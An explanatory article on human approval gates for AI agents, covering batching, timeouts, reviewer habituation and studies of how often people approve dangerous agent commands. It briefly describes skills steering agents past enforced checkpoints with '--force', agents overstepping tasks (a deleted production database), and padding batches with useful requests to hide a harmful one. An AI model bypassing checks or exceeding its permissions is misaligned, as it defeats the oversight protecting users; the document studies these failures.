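# Batched approvals and timeouts in human oversight of AI agents

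## What happens when an agent asks a person for permission?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. A tool can be a shell that runs commands, a web browser, a database or a payment service. The model writes which tool to use and what inputs to give it. Ordinary software then executes the call and returns the result to the model, which generates the next step. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin are agents that mostly write and run software. Others answer customers, handle invoices or maintain servers.

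Tool calls change things outside the conversation, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has read about it. Many agent products therefore stop before certain calls and send a person, the reviewer, an approval request. The request describes the action, and the reviewer allows or refuses it. The approval gate is the part of the software that holds the action in the meantime. Its usefulness depends heavily on whether the reviewer gets requests one by one or in groups, and on what happens when nobody answers in time.

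### The life of one request

Suppose an agent in an accounts department proposes paying an expense claim by writing a call to the payment tool. Before the call runs, a set of rules determines whether a person must approve it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) gives an order for these rules. Deny rules come first and block dangerous actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions run without asking a person. Any action that neither set covers goes to a person for approval.

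The payment falls under neither, so the gate holds it. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its platform, describes how this works. The software records the pending action, adds it to a list the reviewer can open, and notifies the reviewer. It also suspends the task, so the agent does not have to keep running while it waits. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after 4 hours and escalates the request to a manager after 24 hours.

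From here the request can end in three ways:

- The reviewer approves, and the action runs. Cloudflare's sample log stores who decided, when, and for what reason.
- The reviewer rejects, and the action does not run. The agent may look for another route or give up.
- Nobody answers, and the request reaches its timeout. Cloudflare's expense example waits 7 days, then reports an error and stops with the claim unpaid. A comment in the code leaves the developer to choose between escalation and automatic rejection.

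The log in that sample accepts only two values for a decision, "approved" and "rejected", so a request that expired would leave no entry there. Someone who wanted to know how often requests expired without an answer would have to look elsewhere.

The sequence also assumes that the agent cannot bypass the checkpoint. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) studies "skills", which are files of instructions that people load into agents for particular kinds of work. It distinguishes checkpoints that the surrounding software enforces from checkpoints that exist only as instructions for the model to ask. A skill can remove a checkpoint that depends on an instruction. It can also lead the agent to bypass an enforced one, for instance by telling it to add the option "--force" to a command.

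### The four settings

Whoever builds a gate has to settle four things:

- which actions need approval;
- how to group the requests, singly or as a batch (several requests in one notification or on one screen);
- how long a request stays open;
- what silence means when the time runs out.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that write, protect and attack software, proposes five criteria for choosing which actions need a person's approval. Consequence is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong. Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action, and the paper ranks it first "because reversibility converts an error into a cost". Verifiability is whether the action can be checked without relying on the acting model, and adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can shape the action's inputs. Time-criticality is the time available for the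 decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. If a suspicious transfer will clear in two minutes and a person needs ten to judge it, the ratio is 0.2, and even a careful reviewer can't judge each transfer in time.

Designers group permission requests to reduce interruptions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of a programmer who tells an agent to "refactor the authentication module" (reorganise the code that logs users in). That instruction can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command and call to another service, and each pulls the programmer away from other work. A batch replaces these interruptions with one. The reviewer can then answer each request separately (an item-by-item verdict) or allow them all with a single answer (batch approval). These are very different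 acts, though both save the same number of notifications.

An agent waiting for approval of a step can't proceed with it or with any work that depends on it, and the reviewer may be asleep, on holiday or no longer with the company. Cloudflare recommends timeouts "to prevent workflows from waiting indefinitely", although its system can hold a request for months or years if the developer wants that. The right length for a timeout depends on the job. An expense claim can wait a week with little harm, but a request to restart a failing server may be pointless after ten minutes because the server has crashed or somebody has fixed it.

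If nobody answers before the timeout, the system needs a rule for what to do next. It can refuse the action (default-deny), carry it out (default-allow), keep waiting and try to reach someone else, or take a safe fallback prepared in advance, such as copying a file instead of deleting it.

### What products do

Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems in use and 26 security add-ons, as of April 2026. By their count, 15 of the 21 systems (71%) have what they call runtime approval, in which the agent pauses and a person decides. Sixteen let people limit in advance what the agent can access, and 14 let them write rules for its behaviour. Some systems combine these methods, and Claude Code uses all three. The counts are based on public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, so they show that approval is a standard feature but not how often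 people are asked for it each day.

The products differ in how much a single answer covers.

| What the reviewer answers for | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|
| One command | Claude Code, Manus, Copilot CLI, Cursor, Windsurf |
| One call to a tool | LangChain, ChatGPT Actions |
| A plan for the whole task | Devin, which also asks for review of the resulting code |
| Everything of a kind for a session or longer | Copilot CLI's session-wide permissions, Claude Code's "always allow" |
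| A step outside a sealed-off environment (a sandbox) | Codex |

Most permission requests cover a single command or call. The most common options are to allow or deny it, plus an option to remember the choice, which turns one answer into a standing permission for later actions. Reviewers often see little information about the request. Wang and colleagues describe most production prompts as a raw command on a single line, and ChatGPT Actions as asking for permission with no context. Rarer kinds of approval come with fuller displays, such as a side-by-side view of changes to a file.

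IsolateGPT, an academic system, is the only design in the survey that bundles several related actions for a single decision. Batches are more common than this suggests, because requests accumulate at any approval gate that keeps them open while the reviewer is away. Cloudflare's sample screen shows every pending request at once, each with its own "approve" and "reject" buttons. Adding a button that approves them all would turn this into batch approval. Approving a plan is similar, because one yes covers steps that would otherwise each have produced a request, and the reviewer sees those steps only in outline.

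### Consent and veto

The question of what silence means is much older than AI agents. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people direct underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Their Massachusetts Institute of Technology report introduced a scale of ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. Later writers mostly use a shortened version, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints it.

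Levels five and six of the scale apply directly to approval gates. Level five is a system of consent, in which the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. Level six is a system of veto, in which the computer gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

Consent and veto differ only when the reviewer doesn't answer in time. Under consent with a deadline, or default-deny, the action is then blocked, while under veto, or default-allow, it goes ahead. Both systems can use the same screen, with the same buttons and countdown. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) draws the same distinction for weapons: in one arrangement, the program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack, and in the next, the human has only a restricted time to veto the attack. If the operator's radio fails, the attack is prevented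 under the first arrangement but goes ahead under the second.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* calls the scale "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to computer control implies that more of one must mean less of the other. The paper argues for designs that are high on both. A more practical objection for approval gates is that a product rarely operates at a single level. An agent might read files without asking, restart a server unless someone objects within five minutes, and pay an invoice only after someone approves it. The levels therefore describe individual actions better than whole systems.

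An agent's level of autonomy doesn't indicate how bad a mistake would be. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats whether a person must approve an action as a design decision, and whether the action can be undone as a property of the action, which depends on the tool and on how hard it is to roll back in practice. A manager's approval doesn't make a deletion any easier to undo.

### Two errors and forty requests

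A gate can let a harmful action through or block a useful one. Either error can happen because a rule misclassifies the action, the reviewer misjudges it, or the request times out and the action is allowed or blocked automatically.

Huang and Zhou write that too few prompts allow irreversible damage, while too many cause approval fatigue, where people click "approve" by reflex. Past some point, extra questions might therefore add delay and also let more harm through. The same problem arises at the "Approver" level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), where the agent turns to the user only for failures, high-risk situations and consequential actions. The paper leaves open how to prevent "meaningless approvals" and how an agent should recognise a consequential action that the user did not specify beforehand.

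An invented case illustrates both errors. A company runs maintenance agents on its servers to clear temporary files, install updates, restart services and remove old backups to free up disk space. Between midnight and five in the morning, the agents produce 40 approval requests. Thirty-nine are useful and harmless. The other would delete a month-old backup of the customer database, which is the only good backup because every newer copy is corrupt. The request includes the file's name, its age and the disk space to be gained, but not the state of the other copies.

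Removing an old backup is normally safe because newer copies exist. A rule based on the type of command would approve this deletion, and a reviewer who reads only the text of the request might do the same. To catch the mistake, someone has to check a fact that is not on the screen. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent made a destructive mistake of this general kind when it deleted a production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to a sandbox with overly broad access to live data.

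Approving all 40 requests would be right 39 times (97.5%) but would lose the backup. Refusing all 40 would save the backup but block 39 useful jobs. If each blocked job costs the company an amount *c* and the lost backup costs *H*, refusing everything is cheaper whenever *H* is greater than 39*c*. For a customer database, *H* seems likely to be well above that. But if a request like this turns up on only one night in a hundred, refusing everything blocks 3,999 useful jobs for each disaster it prevents, and is cheaper only if *H* is greater than 3,999*c*. Neither policy uses the reviewer's judgment, which is the reason for requiring approval.

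If requests expire after an hour and silence counts as refusal, all 40 have been refused by the time the reviewer arrives at eight. The backup is safe, but none of the maintenance has been done. If silence counts as consent instead, all 40 have run and the backup is gone. If requests never expire, the reviewer finds all 40 waiting, perhaps with a button that approves them all.

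## How carefully do people read requests that come one at a time?

How much batching reduces safety depends on how well reviewers would have judged the same requests one at a time. If a person who finds 40 overnight requests would approve each one without reading it, a button that approves them all saves 39 clicks without reducing safety. In 2026, several researchers tested or surveyed how people handle single requests. In one experiment reviewers caught about one dangerous request in seven, and in another they refused more than half of the unwanted ones. The experiments differed in who reviewed the requests and what the requests looked like.

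### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest test appears in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

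The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic also put the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in which a model answers most requests in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

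| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both judged every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937. The testers would have added very little to what the classifier caught, and about one dangerous command in ten would still have passed both.

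Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the experimenters chose when the command appeared. If they chose at random, the fall is good evidence that attention declines over a session. Otherwise, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

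Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. It decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous but doesn't list them. It also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, offers some reassurance on that point, reporting that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote in that account that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

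The 13.6% therefore applies to one kind of reviewer. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk. A developer with a week of unsaved work on the machine might read more closely. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them usually take more care, and these were professional testers. It's unclear which effect is larger, so the rate for developers at work could be well above 13.6% or somewhat below it.

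### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use (the earlier account gave 93%). The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't settle whether they do. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *h* the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless ones that the reviewer refuses. Then

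approval rate = 1 − *ph* − (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. A reviewer who catches all of them and rejects 2.0% of the harmless ones will approve 97% of requests overall, and so will a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the harmful ones and rejects 2.9% of the harmless ones. When harmful requests are rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often people reject harmless requests. The same users reject whole plans far more often, which is a little more informative because it shows that they are willing to refuse Claude's proposals.

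Users' efforts to avoid being asked are better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad as one that allows any shell command, because it covers any program the agent writes in that language, including one that deletes files. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

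Many users go further than writing rules. By the same account, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Nobody reads requests in those sessions. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that still appear, which come disproportionately from users who have not turned them off.

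Anthropic also had a model grade the severity of any harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode was still optional then, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to keep manual approval, which would widen the gap regardless of how carefully they read requests. Manual approval clearly let serious harm through, but the comparison can't show how much of it a more attentive person would have stopped.

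### An independent test with everyday requests

A much smaller experiment had more favourable results. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people from outside the software industry and had no company sponsorship. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and the tidying up afterwards. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each action separately.

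They approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task (40.3%) and refused the rest. They also approved 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't refusing indiscriminately. On average they spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

Their answers depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Eleven or twelve allowed each of the others:

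- adding travel insurance for $12;
- buying a $25 lounge pass;
- permanently deleting an old timesheet;
- reading recent bank transactions;
- reading private messages.

Without the phone call, the approval rate falls to 32%. Some of these approvals aren't clear mistakes, since a traveller may want $12 insurance that nobody asked for. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had no similar reason to approve dangerous commands, which makes their result look worse.

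The participants in Yan's experiment had nothing of their own at risk either, so low stakes can't fully explain the 13.6%. Their requests were easier to judge because each one stated in plain language what the agent would do, including the amount or the recipient, while a coding agent typically shows a raw command. They also had only 18 requests to answer. And they had just given their opinion on eight example actions, which may have made them more wary.

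Results from another group in the experiment suggest that people who want to be asked don't necessarily read requests carefully. These 35 people could set standing rules before the day began, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching requests that reached them (66.8%). The comparison with the first group isn't quite even, because participants who distrusted a kind of action could block it in advance and never see it. Still, Yan found that this group had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions.

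### Habituation

Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated stimulus habituation. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects*, a study of user interfaces, excludes sensory and muscle fatigue from its definition. A habituated reviewer can still see the prompt and press "deny", but has learned from earlier prompts that little depends on this one.

Security warnings are the best-studied case in computing. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, reports an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures. Brain imaging shows a similar pattern, which *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes as repetition suppression, meaning that parts of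 the brain respond less to an image when it is repeated. In the imaging work that the review covers, activity in visual areas had dropped by the second viewing.

Habituation can also spread to things a person has never seen. *When information security depends on font size* cites studies by Anderson, Vance and others in which people paid less attention to new warnings that resembled familiar ones. This is a serious problem for approval requests because nearly all of them use the same box and buttons. A request to delete a database differs from the fifty file edits before it only in its text, which the reviewer has stopped reading.

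The decline is only partial, and design affects it. In the payment experiments in *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, fraud warnings still slowed people down before they paid. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners answer agents' requests, cites Akhawe and Felt's large 2013 field study of browser warnings as evidence that the way a warning is presented affects how people respond.

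*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses field data on a related task, the review of pull requests (proposed code changes that someone must accept before they join a project). It covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the early part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late part. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects declined over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

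Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this best, because people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as thoroughly. That argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers comment when they find something to complain about, so better code would produce fewer comments as well as more approvals. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. The changes stayed about the same size, but that only rules out shorter pull requests as an explanation.

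### The prevalence effect

People also miss things more often when those things are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner studied this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), using searches like those for knives in luggage or tumours in breast scans. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

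The prevalence effect depends on what fraction of the stimuli are bad, unlike habituation, which depends on how often a similar stimulus has appeared. Varying the look of each prompt might therefore reduce habituation, but dangerous requests would still be just as rare.

People miss a much larger share of items when those items are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people played a game that involved looking for illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, so practice doesn't remove it.

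Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. An early explanation was that people who rarely see a target become biased towards answering that nothing is there. Eye-tracking studies later found that people often don't look at the rare target at all, and sometimes look straight at it and dismiss it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose that people get bored and their minds wander. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, 1,420 times each, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for the larger part of the effect. If that is right, the effects of repetition and boredom overlap in practice, because a long run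 of harmless requests is both repetitive and dull.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people in visual search experiments often miss rare targets because they answer too quickly. When people could correct their last answer, they caught many of their mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity may not be a general cause of high miss rates. An approval gate usually doesn't allow corrections, because the command runs as soon as the reviewer clicks. A delay of a few seconds with an "undo" button would be closer to the conditions in which people did well, though an experiment on pictures can't show that it would work for commands.

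That difference between pictures and commands limits all of this evidence. An X-ray screener has to find a knife hidden among other objects, while someone reviewing a dangerous command can see it plainly but has to understand what it would do. Inattention would hurt both tasks, but the miss rates are unlikely to be the same.

The agent experiments fit the prevalence effect only loosely. In Yan's experiment, 39% of the requests went beyond the task, and people refused most of them. Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous prompt per session, and nearly everyone approved it. For a tester who had already answered 50 prompts, it made up less than 2% of the total. The effect predicts a difference in this direction, but the experiments also differed in many other ways. A separate group of 44 people in Yan's experiment saw only ten requests, chosen by a model, and seven of these went beyond the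 task. They approved 46.1% of those seven, slightly more than the people who saw all 18 requests did. Raising the share of bad requests from 39% to 70% evidently didn't make people more careful, although bad requests were common in both groups.

Habituation is a natural explanation for the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. It explains the 17% less well, because those testers had seen few prompts in the session and still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit from other work, expected danger to be rare, or failed to understand the commands. These possibilities call for different remedies, but the published results don't distinguish between them.

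### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle requests.

| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
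| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and referrals, so the sample may lean towards people with strong opinions about agents. They also relied on self-reports, and suspect that more people have become less careful than admit it. The interviews give some idea of how people become less careful. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, noticed that the requests were all much alike, and then "stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline.

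A larger survey found little sign that developers who review agents' code carefully are also more careful about approving agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven kinds of agent action without close review. 64% often did so for at least one kind. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among everyone else. Reviewing code is an established professional habit with its own tools, and developers apparently don't yet treat permission prompts as part of it.

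Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely when the agents asked for approval.

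Both surveys suggest that people ration their attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21% of respondents often approved the reading of secret or sensitive files without close review, while 36% did so for access to the internet or connected tools. When there are hundreds of requests, it is reasonable to save effort for the ones that look dangerous, provided the reviewer notices them. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of commands chosen to be plainly dangerous, which makes it doubtful that people notice danger as reliably as they say they do.

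### Requests that careful reading can't settle

Some failures would have happened even with an attentive reviewer. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from the issue pages of software projects, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. In 158 reports somebody had suffered harm, another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and checked its work.

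They counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the actions had been approved automatically, such as in "YOLO mode", where the agent runs everything without asking. In 31, the user had been shown an uninformative request. These categories overlap, as do the broader causes. The model's own errors contributed to 168 reports, and the limits of the surrounding software to 218. The reports can't show how often review fails, because a person who refuses a bad command has no reason to post about it. They do suggest that when review fails badly enough for someone to complain in public, it is usually because nobody reviewed the actions before they ran.

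More attention wouldn't have helped with the 31 uninformative requests, because the prompt shows a command, while the damage depends on what the command does to the files. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", a routine step in installing software. Approving it allows whatever code the script contains, none of which is on the screen. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex responded with a dense one-line shell script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The user could also tell Codex not to ask again about the editing command, "sed -i". A user who chose that option to get past the hard-to-read script would have given standing permission for a command that can change other files too.

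## What goes wrong when many requests are approved together?

A person who approves a script without seeing its contents allows several actions with one answer. Batch approval does the same thing openly. People already miss many dangerous requests that arrive one at a time, and batching adds new errors, some of which would remain even if the reviewer read every line.

### How batches form

A developer can group requests on purpose by having the software collect them for an hour and send one digest. Batches also form when nobody is there to answer, as with the 40 maintenance requests that pile up overnight. An "approve all" button is then the quickest way to clear the list.

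A model can also produce a batch by writing several tool calls in a single turn. If more than one needs approval, the software has to pause either once for all of them or once for each. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, pauses once by default. In this "batched" mode, according to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the application receives a list of every call that needs review and sends back a list of decisions in the same order. A newer "per-call" mode pauses separately for each call. LangChain recommends it for new agents and plans to make it the default in its next major release.

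OpenAI's Agents SDK, a similar toolkit, also pauses at the end of a turn and returns all pending approvals together. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the list includes requests from any agents the main agent has called, so one batch can come from several agents. The application can answer some requests and leave the rest open.

Both toolkits take a separate decision for each action, but the developer determines what the reviewer sees. OpenAI's sample code prompts the reviewer about each item in turn. Another developer could show one "yes" button and have the software fill in 40 approvals behind it. Some toolkits make this easy. *Multiple Interrupts*, TanStack's guide for web developers, introduces a function that settles every pending item at once, using the example of a model that has queued three money transfers. The function can treat the items differently, but only if the developer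 writes code for that. An older LangChain example joined all the pending calls into one question.

### One answer for unlike requests

Suppose that each of the 40 overnight requests has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that the batch contains at least one harmful request is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

About 27% of batches contain exactly one bad request, and about 6% contain more. So a batch with any bad requests usually has just one, among 39 useful ones.

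An agent's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because one misunderstanding can affect several steps. If a batch had ten groups of four requests, and each group had a 1% chance of being entirely bad and was otherwise fine, only 9.6% of batches would contain any bad requests, but those batches would contain at least four each. Harm would be rarer and easier to notice than if mistakes were independent, but larger when it occurred.

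Suppose the reviewer reads the whole batch and finds the one bad request, but can only answer "all" or "none". If each useful action is worth *v*, refusing the batch loses 39*v*, so the reviewer does better to approve it whenever the harm is smaller than that. For example, if each maintenance job saves $20 of somebody's time, the 39 good jobs are worth $780, and a reviewer who spots a $500 mistake should still approve the batch. This failure differs from inattention because the reviewer has read everything and judged it correctly.

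The threshold grows with the size of the batch: with *n* requests, one of them bad, it is (*n* − 1)*v*. In a batch of five, the good requests are worth $80, so the reviewer should refuse a $500 mistake that they should accept in a batch of 40. An attacker who can influence what an agent proposes could exploit this by adding useful requests around a harmful one, which makes the harmful request harder to find and the batch more expensive to refuse. Large batches also give the reviewer less reason to read the requests. If the only bad request in the batch of 40 would do less than $780 of damage, the reviewer should approve the batch even after finding it.

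This calculation assumes that refused work is lost. If the agent can resend the 39 good requests without the bad one, refusing the batch only adds a delay and a second review. LangChain lets a reviewer attach an explanation to a rejection, which the model can use when it tries again. Reviewing each request separately is simpler still, because the reviewer can refuse the $500 mistake and approve the other jobs.

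Android phones once showed users a list of the permissions an app wanted before installation, and users could only accept the whole list or cancel. They couldn't refuse one permission, such as access to their contacts, and still install the app. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. According to slides by one of the researchers (Egelman, 2012), 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know the permissions existed. The laboratory's 17% is only about four people, but the survey result was nearly the same.

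Grouping can't fully explain that inattention. The list appeared after people had decided to install the app but before they had used it, so they had little reason to refuse and little idea why a game might need the microphone. With Android 6.0 in 2015, Google replaced the lists with single requests for sensitive permissions, so an app now asks for the camera when it needs the camera. Google changed the timing and the grouping together, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't show which mattered more. Users can now refuse a permission without losing the app, but they see more prompts, which they can learn to dismiss by habit.

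### Less time for each request

Separate buttons don't give the reviewer more time. Someone who spends one minute on 40 requests has 1.5 seconds for each. People in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per decision, and at that pace 40 requests would take more than five minutes. Just looking up whether a newer backup works could take longer than that.

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly worked even faster. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's use of PxDx, a system that checks the procedure on a claim against the patient's diagnosis. The system let doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patients' files. According to an extract in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending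 an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and one medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. At that average speed, 60,000 denials would take 20 hours.

A former Cigna doctor described denying claims as "click and submit" and said that 50 claims took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each, according to the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. As with an approval gate, the software proposed each denial and the doctor approved them in a batch.

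If the figures are right, the doctors can't have been judging individual cases. Their speed doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because that would depend on how good the matching rule was. But even with a good rule, the doctors' signatures would have added almost nothing to it, although the doctors were supposed to provide a medical judgment that the software couldn't.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica in writing that it had created the system, PxDx, to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Patients sued in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that state law required Cigna to examine each claim individually. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes Cigna's reply that the suit was "baseless" and that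 only a small subset of services went through PxDx.

The court hasn't settled who is right. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 it allowed part of the case to continue but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, while letting the plaintiffs amend them. The judge also agreed with Cigna that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Another plaintiff left the case in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August, leaving two. A further *Joint Stipulation* from that month shows that the parties were still exchanging evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the lawyers had agreed to question its witnesses jointly with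 a second class action in Connecticut.

### One warning among 711

A long list can also hide an item by its position. Reviewers see the top first and may never reach the bottom. Similar entries make this worse, because someone who has read ten similar lines will tend to assume the next hundred are the same. Habituation adds to the problem, but even a fresh reviewer will miss a request they don't scroll down to.

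On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. The software built a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which fined the firm £27.8 million, describes what appeared on the trader's screen.

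At 08:56, the system displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up, with only the first 18 visible. Reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. Traders could override "soft" warnings, but "hard" blocks cancelled an order regardless. The pop-up offered two options, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without scrolling down.

Most of the 711 lines were soft warnings, mainly about individual orders above $50 million or 30% of a stock's usual daily trading. The intended $58 million, spread over 349 stocks, would have come to about $166,000 per order. Hundreds of warnings about orders above $50 million were therefore a strong sign that the whole basket was wrong. A trader looking at 18 lines would have had trouble telling whether the list contained 20 lines or 700.

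The FCA criticised Citigroup for putting every kind of warning into the same pop-up and for letting traders override the warnings without scrolling through them. Forcing the trader to scroll might have helped, but a short confirmation screen with the correct total didn't stop the mistake either. After hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion, the system showed that 291 orders remained, worth about $196 billion in total, and the trader clicked "OK". The length of the first list therefore can't be the whole explanation.

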